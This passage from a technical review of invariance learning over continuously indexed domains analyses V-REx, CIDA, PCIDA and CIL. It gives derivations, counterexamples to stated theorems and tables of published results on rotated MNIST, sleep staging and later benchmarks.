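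At that point the order of the index can stand in for the missing second example. Krueger and colleagues note that the V-REx penalty equals the average squared difference between the risks of all pairs of domains, up to a factor of two. If each domain is a single example with loss $\ell_i$, then every such squared difference contains noise of about $2\sigma^2$. Pairs that are far apart in time also contain the drift. Pairs of neighbours contain almost only noise, because the true risk has hardly had time to change. Half the average squared difference between neighbours therefore estimates $\sigma^2$, and subtracting it from the total variance leaves the drift:

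$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) - \frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(\ell_{i+1} - \ell_i)^2 \;\approx\; \mathrm{Var}_t[R(t)].$$

Apart from small terms at the two ends, this equals the covariance between each loss and the next one in time. This formula and the figures that follow are derived from the argument above, not from training runs.

For coloured MNIST with a separate index value for every image, the formula gives 0.0025 for colour (standard error 0.0006) and 0 for shape (standard error 0.0008). Using more neighbours makes the estimate more precise, and pairing each image with the next 50 lowers the standard error for shape to about 0.00012. The number of neighbours then plays the role of the bin width, and too wide a window still averages the drift away, but no cuts can fall in the wrong place. In the seasonal example over many years, pairing each example with all those in the following eighth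 of a year recovers 0.018 of the variance of 0.02, wherever the calendar begins.

The formula works only if neighbouring examples have independent errors given the index. If one writer produced a run of consecutive digits, or a brief fault affected a server for several minutes, neighbours share an error and the formula counts it as drift. The half-sample method has the same weakness within a bin.

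The other difficulty is that an unbiased estimate of zero is negative about half the time, and a flexible network that sees the same pairs repeatedly in training can push the estimate below zero by fitting their errors. Drawing new pairs at every step helps, but the network can still memorize the training labels. Every loss is then close to zero, and the penalty vanishes with or without the correction. Lin and colleagues describe overfitting in large networks as a general weakness of invariance learning, including their own method.

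## Features whose distribution does not move with the index

IRM and REx compare losses across domains, so they need labels in every domain they compare. A method that compares features needs only inputs and their index values, so it can use unlabelled data from the test domains. Continuously indexed domain adaptation (CIDA), by Wang and colleagues, does this for a numeric index $t$. It aims for marginal invariance, meaning that the features have the same distribution at every value of $t$.

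### Hiding the index from a regressor

CIDA trains three networks together. The featurizer, or encoder, computes features $z = \Phi(x, t)$ from the input $x$ and the index $t$. Because it receives $t$, it can undo a known effect of the index. For example, if $t$ is the angle of a rotated image, the encoder can rotate the image back. The predictor $w$ computes the label from $z$, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the index from $z$.

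The discriminator is the new part. In domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), an earlier and widely used method, the discriminator classifies which domain an example comes from. Such a classifier ignores how far apart two domains are, even when the index is something like a patient's age. CIDA's discriminator predicts the index as a number, and its loss grows with the distance between the prediction and the true value. With squared error the objective is

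$$\min_{\Phi, w}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(w(z), y)\big] \;-\; \lambda_d\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[(D(z) - t)^2\big].$$

The first term is the label loss on the labelled source domains. The second covers all the data, including the unlabelled target domains. Maximizing over $D$ makes the discriminator's squared error as small as possible. Minimizing over $\Phi$ favours features that keep the label loss low but from which the discriminator cannot recover the index. The constant $\lambda_d$ sets the balance between these two aims.

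Training alternates between the encoder and the discriminator, which can be unstable. While the discriminator is fixed, the encoder does best by giving old patients the features that the discriminator associates with young ones, because this causes a larger error than removing all information about age would. The discriminator then learns the reversed relation, and the cycle can repeat. The theorems of Wang and colleagues do not cover this instability because they assume that the discriminator is optimal for every encoder.

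### Only the average index has to match

With the encoder fixed, the discriminator can choose its output $d$ separately for each feature value $z$. Its expected error there is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d - t)^2 \mid z\big] = \mathrm{Var}(t \mid z) + \big(d - \mathbb{E}[t \mid z]\big)^2,$$

which is smallest at $d = \mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$. The best discriminator therefore outputs the average index of all examples with those features, and the loss that remains is the variance of the index around that average. By the law of total variance,

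$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(t \mid z)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(t) - \mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[t \mid z]\big).$$

The encoder is trained to maximize this and cannot change $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, so it is optimal exactly when $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$ is the same for every $z$. Features independent of $t$ meet this condition, but so do many features that depend on $t$.

Suppose photographs are spread evenly over one calendar year, and a feature records whether there is snow on the ground. Snow appears with probability $0.5 + 0.4\cos(2\pi t)$ at time $t$ in years, so it is in 90% of pictures at New Year and 10% in early July. The average date of the snowy pictures is the beginning of July, because January and December balance, and the snow-free pictures have the same average date. The best discriminator therefore predicts the same date for both, so CIDA does not push the encoder to remove a feature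 that nearly separates winter from summer.

A discriminator that classifies bins does not have this gap. Its best possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the bin given the features, which is highest only when features and bin are independent. If every network were perfectly trained, a classifier over fine bins would therefore align the features more completely than CIDA's regressor. Any advantage of regression has to come from how networks learn from limited data.

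### Matching the variance as well

The probabilistic version, PCIDA, has a discriminator that outputs a mean $\mu(z)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(z)$ for the index. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, up to a constant:

$$\frac{(\mu(z) - t)^2}{2\sigma^2(z)} + \frac12 \log \sigma^2(z).$$

The best choices are $\mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$ and $\sigma^2(z) = \mathrm{Var}(t \mid z)$. Substituting them makes the first term equal to ½ on average and leaves

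$$\frac12 + \frac12\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \mathrm{Var}(t \mid z)\big] \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac12 \log \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave and the average conditional variance cannot exceed the total. Equality requires both the mean and the variance of $t$ to be the same for every $z$. In the snow example, the variance of the date is 0.124 squared years for snowy pictures and 0.043 for the others, so PCIDA penalizes the feature that CIDA misses.

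Features can also pass this test and still depend on the index. Suppose a quarter of the data comes from each of years 1 and 3, three eighths from year 2, and a sixteenth from each of years 0 and 4. The year then has mean 2 and variance 1 among both the odd years and the even years. A feature that takes one value in odd years and another in even years therefore puts PCIDA at its optimum, even though it perfectly separates the two groups.

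Seasons are a less contrived example of the same problem. If the photographs cover ten years instead of one, the variance of the date is 8.37 for the snowy pictures and 8.29 for the others. Snow therefore barely helps the discriminator predict the date, so the encoder gains almost nothing by removing it. CIDA accepts a vector as index, so one remedy is to add $\cos(2\pi t)$ as a second component. Snow would then help the discriminator, because this component averages $+0.4$ over the snowy pictures and $-0.4$ over the rest.

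Wang and colleagues also describe a version whose discriminator outputs a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture could represent any distribution of $t$ given $z$, the discriminator's lowest possible loss would be the conditional entropy of $t$ given $z$, and the encoder would do best by making $z$ fully independent of $t$. They give no theorem for the mixture, and say only that they believe richer distributions can match higher moments.

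They argue in their supplement that matching the mean and variance of $t$ given $z$ is a stronger requirement than matching the mean and variance of $z$ given $t$, because features take far more values than the index. But that depends on the features. A snow feature, for example, takes two values, while the date takes very many. Matching the average of the snow feature at every date would make it completely independent of the date, while matching the average date at both values of the feature leaves the whole seasonal cycle in place.

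### Does alignment keep the information about the label?

An encoder that outputs a constant hides the index perfectly and is useless. The third theorem of Wang and colleagues is meant to rule out a conflict between hiding the index and predicting the label. It says that if $t$ and $y$ are independent and all three networks are trained to the optimum, the encoder maximizes the discriminator's loss and still keeps everything that input and index reveal about the label:

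$$H(y \mid z) = H(y \mid x, t),$$

where $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $y$ that remains.

The proof rests on one particular encoder, which outputs the posterior probability of each label, $P(y \mid x, t)$. This output does keep all the information about the label. The proof then takes it to be independent of $t$ because $y$ is, and this does not follow. Independence of $y$ and $t$ fixes only the average of the posterior at each index value,

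$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y=1 \mid x, t) \mid t\big] = P(y = 1),$$

and leaves its spread free to change.

In a small example, half the data has $t=0$ and half has $t=1$, and the two classes are equally common in both halves. In the early half the input equals the label. In the late half the input is a coin flip, perhaps because a sensor has worn out. The posterior for class 1 is 0 or 1 early and ½ late, so one can tell from the posterior which half an example comes from.

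No other encoder avoids this problem, so the theorem is false as stated. Keeping all the information requires $P(y \mid z) = P(y \mid x, t)$ for every example. Such features must separate the early examples, whose posterior is 0 or 1, from the late ones, whose posterior is ½. The average index given the features is then 0 for the early examples and 1 for the late ones, so even the weak form of alignment that CIDA requires fails.

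How much alignment harms prediction depends on the case. In the example, the raw input is a fair coin in both halves, so an encoder that outputs it unchanged is perfectly aligned. A predictor using this encoding is right 75% of the time, as accurate as any predictor can be, but its confidence is 75% throughout while its accuracy is 100% early and 50% late. Its entropy is 0.56 nats, against 0.35 for the full posterior. The aligned encoding scores better than the posterior under CIDA's objective once $\lambda_d$ exceeds about 0.86.

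Aligning the features can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the early inputs reveal the label, as before, while the late inputs identify 40% of the positive examples with certainty and reveal nothing about the remaining examples. The best late classifier labels only the identified examples positive. These make up a fifth of all late examples, and the classifier's error is 30%. With aligned features, a fixed predictor must label the same share of examples positive in both periods. The right share early is half, so the predictor must label a further 30% of late examples positive, most of them wrongly, and its late error rises to 37.5%.

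The theorem's conclusion holds when the posterior has the same distribution at every index value. For example, if images are rotated by a known angle, the encoder can undo the rotation. The upright images have the same distribution at every angle, and the label is as easy to predict from them at 200 degrees as at 20.

The theorem also does not distinguish source domains from target domains. Its entropy is written as if labels were available in every domain, but CIDA's label loss covers only the source domains. Keeping the label information in the source domains does not guarantee correct predictions in the target domains.

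### Aligned features that carry the wrong labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of this last failure. Source inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Target inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain. An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input gives both domains the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, but with opposite labels. Any classifier on these features that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. Reflecting the target inputs instead of shifting them would have aligned the domains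 equally well and made their labels agree, so the feature distributions alone give no reason to prefer either encoder.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose the encoder keeps a single feature with the values $+1$ and $-1$. Colour predicts the label better than shape in years 0 to 2, so the encoder outputs colour there and the predictor learns to follow it. In year 8 the encoder, which knows the year, could output any of four features:

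| Output of the encoder in year 8 | Accuracy of the predictor in year 8 |
|---|---|
| Colour | 10% |
| Colour with its sign reversed | 90% |
| Shape | 75% |
| Shape with its sign reversed | 25% |

Each of the four is $+1$ half the time, exactly as in the training years, so the discriminator's loss is the same for all of them. Keeping both features does not determine the choice either, because shape and colour agree in 70% of pictures in year 0 and in 30% in year 8, and reversing either one restores the 70%. The choice depends on how the network happens to vary with $t$. A network whose output changes little from year to year keeps using colour and ends at 10% accuracy.

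Zhao and colleagues turn their example into an upper bound on the target error. Written for the features, with $f_S$ and $f_T$ as the true labelling rules in source and target, it reads

$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \varepsilon_S + d(S, T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\}.$$

Training reduces the source error $\varepsilon_S$, and alignment reduces the distance $d$ between the two feature distributions. The last term measures how much the relation between features and label differs between the domains, so it is small only if conditional invariance nearly holds. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a similar decomposition and describes a trade-off between its last two terms, in which making the representation more invariant can make it harder for any one classifier to do well in both domains.

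A lower bound applies when the label frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \frac12 \Big( d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T) \Big)^2$$

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, which runs from 0 to 1. The argument has three steps. A shared predictor cannot make the distributions of its predictions differ more than those of its inputs. The distance between predicted and true labels in a domain is at most the square root of the error there. The triangle inequality then joins the pieces. If the features match exactly, the second distance is zero, and the label frequencies alone force some error. The bound also holds when source and target have different encoders, so giving the encoder the index, as CIDA does, is no way round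 it.

The Jensen–Shannon formula gives a weak bound in practice, and for two classes, comparing the shares of positive predictions and positive labels gives a stronger one. With fully aligned features, a shared predictor labels the same share $q$ of examples positive in both domains, so its error in each domain is at least the gap between $q$ and the true share. If the share of positive labels rises from 50% in year 0 to 65% in year 8, the two error rates must add up to at least 15 points, while the Jensen–Shannon formula gives a bound of only 0.8 points. With a continuous index, the average error is at least the average distance of the positive share from its median, which is 3.75 points for a steady rise from 50% to 65%.

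*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the lower bound that methods which align features and minimize the source error are fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. Better alignment raises the lower bound on the error, but an unadapted model's error may be far above that bound, so alignment can still reduce it.

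Experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit this reading. They trained DANN to transfer digit recognition between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the digits in different proportions. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose steeply within the first ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept rising. Alignment seems to have helped at first and then done harm as training continued, although other causes, such as overfitting, could produce the same curve.

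Wang and colleagues give one paragraph to the case where the index and the label are dependent. They argue that binning the index loses information about the label that a continuous index keeps. The continuous index does keep that information, but marginal invariance requires the features to contain no information about the index.

### Circles, sine waves and rotated digits

Wang and colleagues compare CIDA with five earlier adaptation methods and a "source-only" model that has no adaptation. For ADDA and MDD, they merged all data into one source and one target domain. For DANN, its variant CDANN, and CUA, which adapts step by step from the nearest domain to the farthest, they divided the index into several domains. All methods used the same network architecture, and every encoder received the index as an input, so access to the index does not explain CIDA's advantage over these baselines,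 which should come from the discriminator's loss.

CIDA behaves as intended on two toy problems, Circle and Sine. Circle has 30 domains of points on a circle, with labels in the first six and a class boundary that moves steadily with the index. Sine has 12 domains, each covering a sixth of a period of a sine wave, with labels in the first five. In both, CIDA's plotted boundary follows the true one, while those of the baselines are wrong or ragged. CUA came closest on Circle, but on Sine one failed step spoiled all the steps after it. Wang and colleagues publish only plots for these problems, not accuracies. The plots show the network's boundary indirectly, because each one comes from a second classifier fitted to the network's predictions.

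The first experiment with quantitative results uses Rotating MNIST, where the domain index is the rotation angle. Images rotated by 0 to 45 degrees have labels, and the target domains cover the remaining 315 degrees. The table gives accuracies in per cent on the target images.

| Method | Average | 45°–90° | 180°–225° | Worst 45° interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 48.1 | 81.4 | 41.4 | 29.8 |
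| ADDA | 47.2 | 70.2 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| DANN | 56.3 | 80.1 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| CUA | 61.5 | 73.9 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| CIDA | 85.7 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 56.7 |
| PCIDA | 87.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 80.0 |

The 24-point gap between CIDA and the best baseline is far too large to be chance. PCIDA adds little to the average but makes the results much more even across angles. Between 90 and 135 degrees, CIDA drops to 56.7%, below CUA's 60.1%, while PCIDA scores 82.2%.

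This problem is also especially favourable to marginal invariance. Each interval of 45 degrees contains the same 60,000 digits, so the label frequencies do not change with the index, and an encoder that knows the angle can undo the rotation without losing information. The shared architecture includes a spatial transformer, a component that takes the image and the angle and outputs a rotation to apply, so the encoder could easily learn to do this. The source-only model had the same component, but nothing in its training encouraged it to apply the correct rotation beyond 45 degrees.

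The number of target domains for DANN is unclear, because the results table lists one and the text gives seven. CUA scores lower than in its original publication. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their use of all angles instead of eight fixed ones and to a different network.

### Sleep stages indexed by age

In the harder medical experiments, the task is to classify 30 seconds of a sleeper's breathing as awake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM sleep. The data come from three studies, SHHS (2,651 people), MESA (2,055) and SOF (453), with about 1,000 segments per person. The domain index is age. The table shows accuracies in per cent, with the best of the five adaptation baselines in each row.

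| Task | Source-only | Best baseline | CIDA | PCIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extrapolation to older people* | | | | |
| SHHS, 44–52 to 52–90 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| MESA, 54–58 to 58–95 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| SOF, 75–82 to 82–90 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| *Interpolation to the ages in between* | | | | |
| SHHS, 52–75 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| MESA, 58–75 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
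| SOF, 79–86 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| *Transfer between studies* | | | | |
| SOF to SHHS | 75.6 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| SOF to MESA | 74.0 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| SHHS to MESA | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| MESA to SHHS | 80.7 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| SHHS to SOF | 78.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| MESA to SOF | 75.9 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 |

CIDA gains 2 to 2.6 points over the source-only model in extrapolation and nothing in interpolation. Wang and colleagues attribute the second result to the fact that a model trained on both sides of a gap already does well inside it. CIDA beats the best baseline in only three of the six transfers, while PCIDA beats it in all twelve rows. PCIDA's largest gains, 4.5 and 6 points over source-only, come when it is trained on labels from SOF, whose participants are all 72 or older, and tested on a study with a much wider age range. This is some evidence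 that it helps to match more than the mean.

The gains are consistent in direction but much smaller than on the rotated digits, and Wang and colleagues give no standard deviations. Segments from the same sleeper are alike, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of people than to the number of segments, and SOF has a few hundred people at most. Transfers between studies also involve changes other than age. Two studies may differ in equipment and recruitment, which an age index does not describe.

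Wang and colleagues do not report how the mix of sleep stages changes with age, so the size of the lower bound is unknown here. Error rates are between 15% and 28%, so alignment could help even if it makes a few points of error unavoidable.

Age is one of eleven variables that SHHS records and that Wang and colleagues tried as an index. The others include resting heart rate, gender, pain and several scores for physical and emotional health. On the extrapolation task for SHHS, the accuracy rises with the number of variables:

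| Method | Age only | 2 variables | 4 variables | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 77.4 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| CIDA | 79.8 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| PCIDA | 80.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 82.6 |

The source-only model received the same variables as inputs and gained 0.3 points from them, so the extra information helps mainly through the discriminator. PCIDA's lead over CIDA vanishes as variables are added, possibly because matching eleven averages at once already constrains the features a good deal, and matching the variances then adds less. Not all of these variables are continuous in any useful sense, since gender has two values and the regressor acts much like a classifier for it.

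### Later work on CIDA

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025) come closest to an independent test in *Continuous Domain Generalization*. They ran the version of CIDA for vector indices as a baseline for their own method, NeuralLTO, which generates different model parameters for each index value. They also removed the unlabelled target data, so CIDA could align only the training domains with each other. The table gives averages over five runs of the error rate in per cent or, in the last row, the mean absolute error. "ERM with index" is ordinary training with the index as an additional input.

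| Task | Index | ERM | ERM with index | CIDA | NeuralLTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents, scaled and rotated | scale, angle | 34.7 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, rotated, recoloured, part-covered | strength of each change | 31.8 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | climate of the country | 37.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 | 35.9 |
| Subject of a paper from its title | publisher | 35.6 | 38.1 | 35.3 | 34.7 |
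| Gender from yearbook portraits | year | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Taxi traffic in Beijing | land use of the district | 16.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 15.1 |

On the four real datasets, CIDA is within 0.4 of plain ERM, sometimes better and sometimes worse, and on the first three the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On the crescents, CIDA is 20 points better than ERM, but ERM with the index as an input does equally well, so the alignment term appears to add nothing. CIDA beats both only on the altered MNIST digits, by about 4 points, and it still gets more than a quarter of those images wrong.

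Cai and colleagues attribute CIDA's weak results to the distance it relies on. From plots of the decision boundaries on the crescents in four test domains, they conclude that CIDA partly captures the scaling but misses the rotation, and that alignment by distance does not preserve the geometry of such changes. The task also violates the assumption behind marginal invariance less than one might think, since an encoder given the scale and angle could undo both, as on Rotating MNIST. The lack of target data is at least as likely to explain the weak results. Without target data, CIDA's objective does not constrain the encoder at index values absent from training, and Cai and colleagues themselves point out that CIDA was built for a setting with access to the target domains. Their figures are evidence about CIDA in domain generalization and do not bear on the adaptation results of Wang and colleagues.

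Another complaint is that adversarial training is unstable. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make it in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, and replace min–max optimization with a regression that learns how the features move from one domain to the next. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Domain Selection for Continuous Domain Adaptation*, still align features, but through a chain of intermediate domains that reinforcement learning selects. Both methods adapt along a path of domains, so they are closer to CUA than to CIDA, which aligns the whole range at once.

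Wang and colleagues' project page lists two successors to CIDA that move away from the numeric index. *Graph-Relational Domain Adaptation* (2022) handles domains whose relations form a graph, and *Domain-Indexing Variational Bayes* (2023) infers the index from the data.

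## Labels that do not depend on the index once the features are known

The distribution of colour never changes, so colour satisfies marginal invariance even though its relation to the label changes. Continuous invariance learning (CIL), the method of Lin and colleagues, targets the relation between features and label by aiming for conditional invariance, $y \perp t \mid \Phi(x)$. It needs no data from the test domains, but it does need labels.

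Lin and colleagues check whether the label depends on the date once the features are known by predicting the date instead of the label. They can do this because independence is symmetric, so if the date carries no information about the label given the features, the label carries none about the date either. Estimating how the label depends on the features at each date and then comparing dates is not feasible with one example per date, but there are only a few classes, and each has many examples.

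### Predicting the date twice

CIL trains two regressors alongside the featurizer $\Phi$ and the classifier $w$. The regressor $h$ predicts the index from the features alone, and $g$ predicts it from the features and the label. If the features are invariant, the label does not help and $g$ does no better than $h$. The objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w(\Phi(x)),y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_h \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[(h(\Phi(x))-t)^2 - (g(\Phi(x),y)-t)^2\big] = 0.$$

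In practice a penalty replaces the constraint:

$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(w(\Phi(x)),y) + \lambda\big((h(\Phi(x))-t)^2 - (g(\Phi(x),y)-t)^2\big)\Big].$$

Maximizing over $g$ and minimizing over $h$ make both squared errors as small as possible, so the penalty compares the best prediction of the date by $g$ with the best by $h$.

In the running example, colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of the training pictures from years 0 to 2 whose colour is $+1$. These pictures come on average from year 0.96. The other 20% come on average from year 1.17, because colour becomes a less accurate predictor over time. Knowing the label therefore improves the guess of the date. For pictures with shape $+1$, the average year is 1 for either label. The table gives the risk and the penalty for each set of features, with squared error as the label loss.

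| Features kept | Label risk | CIL penalty (squared years) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.53 | 0.0057 |
| Colour | 0.64 | 0.0069 |
| Shape | 0.75 | 0 |

Shape alone has the lowest total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 39. This threshold depends on the unit of the index and would be about 0.0003 if $t$ counted days instead of years.

CIL also allows changes that marginal invariance rules out, such as writers coming to favour high digits. Over the eight years of that example, the average year is 4.3 for pictures with shape $+1$ and 3.4 for the others, so $h$ can partly predict the date from shape. Adding the label does not improve that prediction, so the penalty stays at zero. CIDA would train its encoder to hide the change.

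### The part of the date that the label explains

For fixed features $z = \Phi(x)$, the best $h$ outputs $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$ and the best $g$ outputs $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z, y]$. The errors that remain are conditional variances, and by the law of total variance their difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(t \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(t \mid z, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[t \mid z, y] \,\big|\, z\big)\Big].$$

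The penalty is the variance in the index that the label explains beyond what the features explain. It cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when every class has the same average index at each feature value.

With two classes it has a simple form. At a given feature value, let $p(t)$ be the probability of the positive label at date $t$, and let $q$ be its average over the dates of the examples with that feature value. The average dates of the positive and negative examples differ by $\mathrm{Cov}(t,p)/(q(1-q))$. Since a share $q$ of the examples is positive, the penalty at that feature value is

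$$q(1-q)\left(\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,p)}{q(1-q)}\right)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,p)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The covariance is the slope of the best linear fit of $p$ on $t$, multiplied by the variance of $t$. With a binary label, CIL therefore penalizes only a linear trend in the feature's reliability.

The same formula explains why CIL can work with a single example per date. The penalty divided by the variance of $t$ is the squared correlation between label and date among examples with the same features. For colour in the running example this is 0.021, so the correlation is about 0.14 in absolute value. A correlation measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt n$, so about 200 pictures of one colour are enough to put it two standard errors from zero, whether they come from ten dates or 200. Sampling error still makes the measured penalty of an invariant feature slightly positive,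 by about $\mathrm{Var}(t)/n$ for two classes and $n$ examples with the same feature value, but this excess does not grow with the number of domains. This fits CIL's lead over REx and IRMv1 in the 1,024-domain experiment.

The argument relies on having many examples per class, and Lin and colleagues accordingly state that the method assumes a discrete label.

### The theorem and the finite-sample bound

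Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues makes two assumptions: the family of functions available to $h$ contains $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$, and the family available to $g$ contains $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z, y]$. Under these assumptions, the constraint holds if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid \Phi(x), y] \quad \text{for every label } y.$$

The theorem follows from the derivation above. Lin and colleagues write that, by this theorem, CIL "can still effectively extract invariant features" with one sample per domain, where REx fails. The theorem does not establish this, because it concerns exact expectations and does not account for sample size. It also shows only that averages are equal, which is a weaker condition than conditional independence.

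A separate result covers finite samples. Let $Q^*$ be the penalized objective on the true training distribution with the best possible $g$, and let training reach its optimum up to errors $\epsilon_1$ (for $w$, $\Phi$ and $h$) and $\epsilon_2$ (for $g$). Then for any $\eta > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q^*(\hat w, \hat\Phi, \hat h) \;\le\; (1+\eta)\inf_{w,\Phi,h} Q^* + \frac{1+\eta}{\eta}\Big(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \tilde O(1/n)\log(1/\delta)\Big).$$

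If $\eta$ is fixed, the factor $1+\eta$ stays the same as the data grow. Choosing $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ makes the whole excess shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, if the optimization errors shrink like $1/n$. The full version in the appendix also contains a stability term, which measures how much the trained networks change when one training example changes. This term must also shrink like $1/n$ for the $\tilde O(1/n)$ in the bound to hold.

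The other assumptions are that gradients are bounded and smooth, that the objective is strongly concave in $g$, and that it is strongly convex in $w$, $\Phi$ and $h$ together. The convexity assumption is the problem. Take one-dimensional linear networks with $\Phi(x) = \varphi x$, $h(z) = az$ and $g(z,y) = cz$. The curvature of the penalty in $\varphi$ is

$$2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,(a^2 - c^2),$$

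which is negative whenever $|c| > |a|$ and outweighs any fixed curvature in the label loss once $c$ is large enough. Strong convexity would have to hold for every $g$, so it fails even here. Lin and colleagues point out that the objective is convex in $w$ and $h$ when both are linear, but this leaves out $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is fixed, the penalty at the best $h$ and $g$ is a constant and $w$ is trained as in ERM, so the bound is on firm ground only where CIL has no effect. They also cite theoretical work in which very large networks train much like convex systems, which is a reason for hope about training but does not make the assumption true.

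### A drift with zero penalty

Let the index be uniform on $[0,1]$, with balanced labels, and compare two ways in which the reliability of colour can change:

$$p(t) = 0.9 - 0.4\,t \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(t) = 0.9 - 0.4\,|2t-1|.$$

In the steady decline, colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 50%. In the rise and fall, it climbs from 50% to 90% at the midpoint and returns to 50%. The agreement values have the same distribution in both cases, with an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.0133, so the drift is equally large.

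For the steady decline, $\mathrm{Cov}(t,p) = -0.4/12 = -0.033$, and the penalty is $0.00111/0.21 = 0.0053$. For the rise and fall, colour is as reliable at each date before the midpoint as at the date equally far after it. The correctly and incorrectly coloured pictures therefore both have an average date of 0.5, so the covariance and the penalty are zero. The penalty is still zero if the features include shape as well as colour, because the same symmetry holds for each combination of the two. Ordinary training therefore already satisfies CIL's constraint, and no value of $\lambda$ will remove colour. If the fall continued past the training period, colour would agree with the label only 10% of the time at $t=1.5$.

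An exact mirror image is unlikely in real data, but seasonal patterns come close. In the seasonal example, colour's agreement is $0.7 + 0.2\sin(2\pi t)$. If the data cover one year, the straight-line trend captures 61% of the variance in reliability, because the sine starts at its average and is high in the first half of the year and low in the second. If the data start three months later, the sine becomes a cosine and the covariance is zero. Over ten years the starting month matters less, since the trend captures at most 0.6% of the variance. The label then explains at most 0.06% of the variance in the date, and detecting that takes about 7,000 pictures of one colour, compared with about 70 for the one-year data that start at the sine's average.

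In an appendix, Lin and colleagues discuss first moments using an example with two domains, where colour always agrees with the label in one and agrees half the time in the other. They find that the average index for each class separates the spurious feature from the invariant one as well as comparing label averages across domains would. This always holds with two index values, because the average of $t$ then determines its whole distribution. With three or more values, the average no longer determines the distribution, and agreement rates of 50%, 90% and 50% in years 1, 2 and 3 give a penalty of zero.

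### Features that reveal the date

Features that determine the date exactly can also satisfy the constraint without being invariant in the intended sense, as features with equal averages can. In this case $\mathrm{Var}(t \mid z) = 0$, so the label cannot improve the prediction of the date and the penalty is zero. Full conditional independence also holds, because the date is fixed given the features and the label cannot vary with it. The classifier can then follow colour's changing reliability, just as if it received $t$ as an input.

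Partial information about the date also lowers the penalty. In the running example, suppose that some detail of the picture shows which of the two training years it dates from. Colour alone has a penalty of 0.0069, but adding that detail lowers it to 0.0005, because most of the trend lies between the two years and the features now account for that part.

How often this matters depends on the inputs. A yearbook portrait is likely to show its decade through clothes, hair and film. In the house-price data, the year of construction is both the index and one of the 17 explanatory variables that Lin and colleagues list. If the network receives it as an input, ordinary training satisfies the constraint. Coloured MNIST images contain almost no information about the date, so experiments on them do not test this weakness.

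### An algorithm that does not match the objective

The training algorithm in the October 2023 preprint of Lin and colleagues has two steps per batch. It first updates $g$ by gradient ascent on $g$'s squared error, and then updates $w$, $\Phi$ and $h$ by gradient descent on

$$\ell(w(\Phi(x)),y) + \lambda\,(h(\Phi(x))-t)^2.$$

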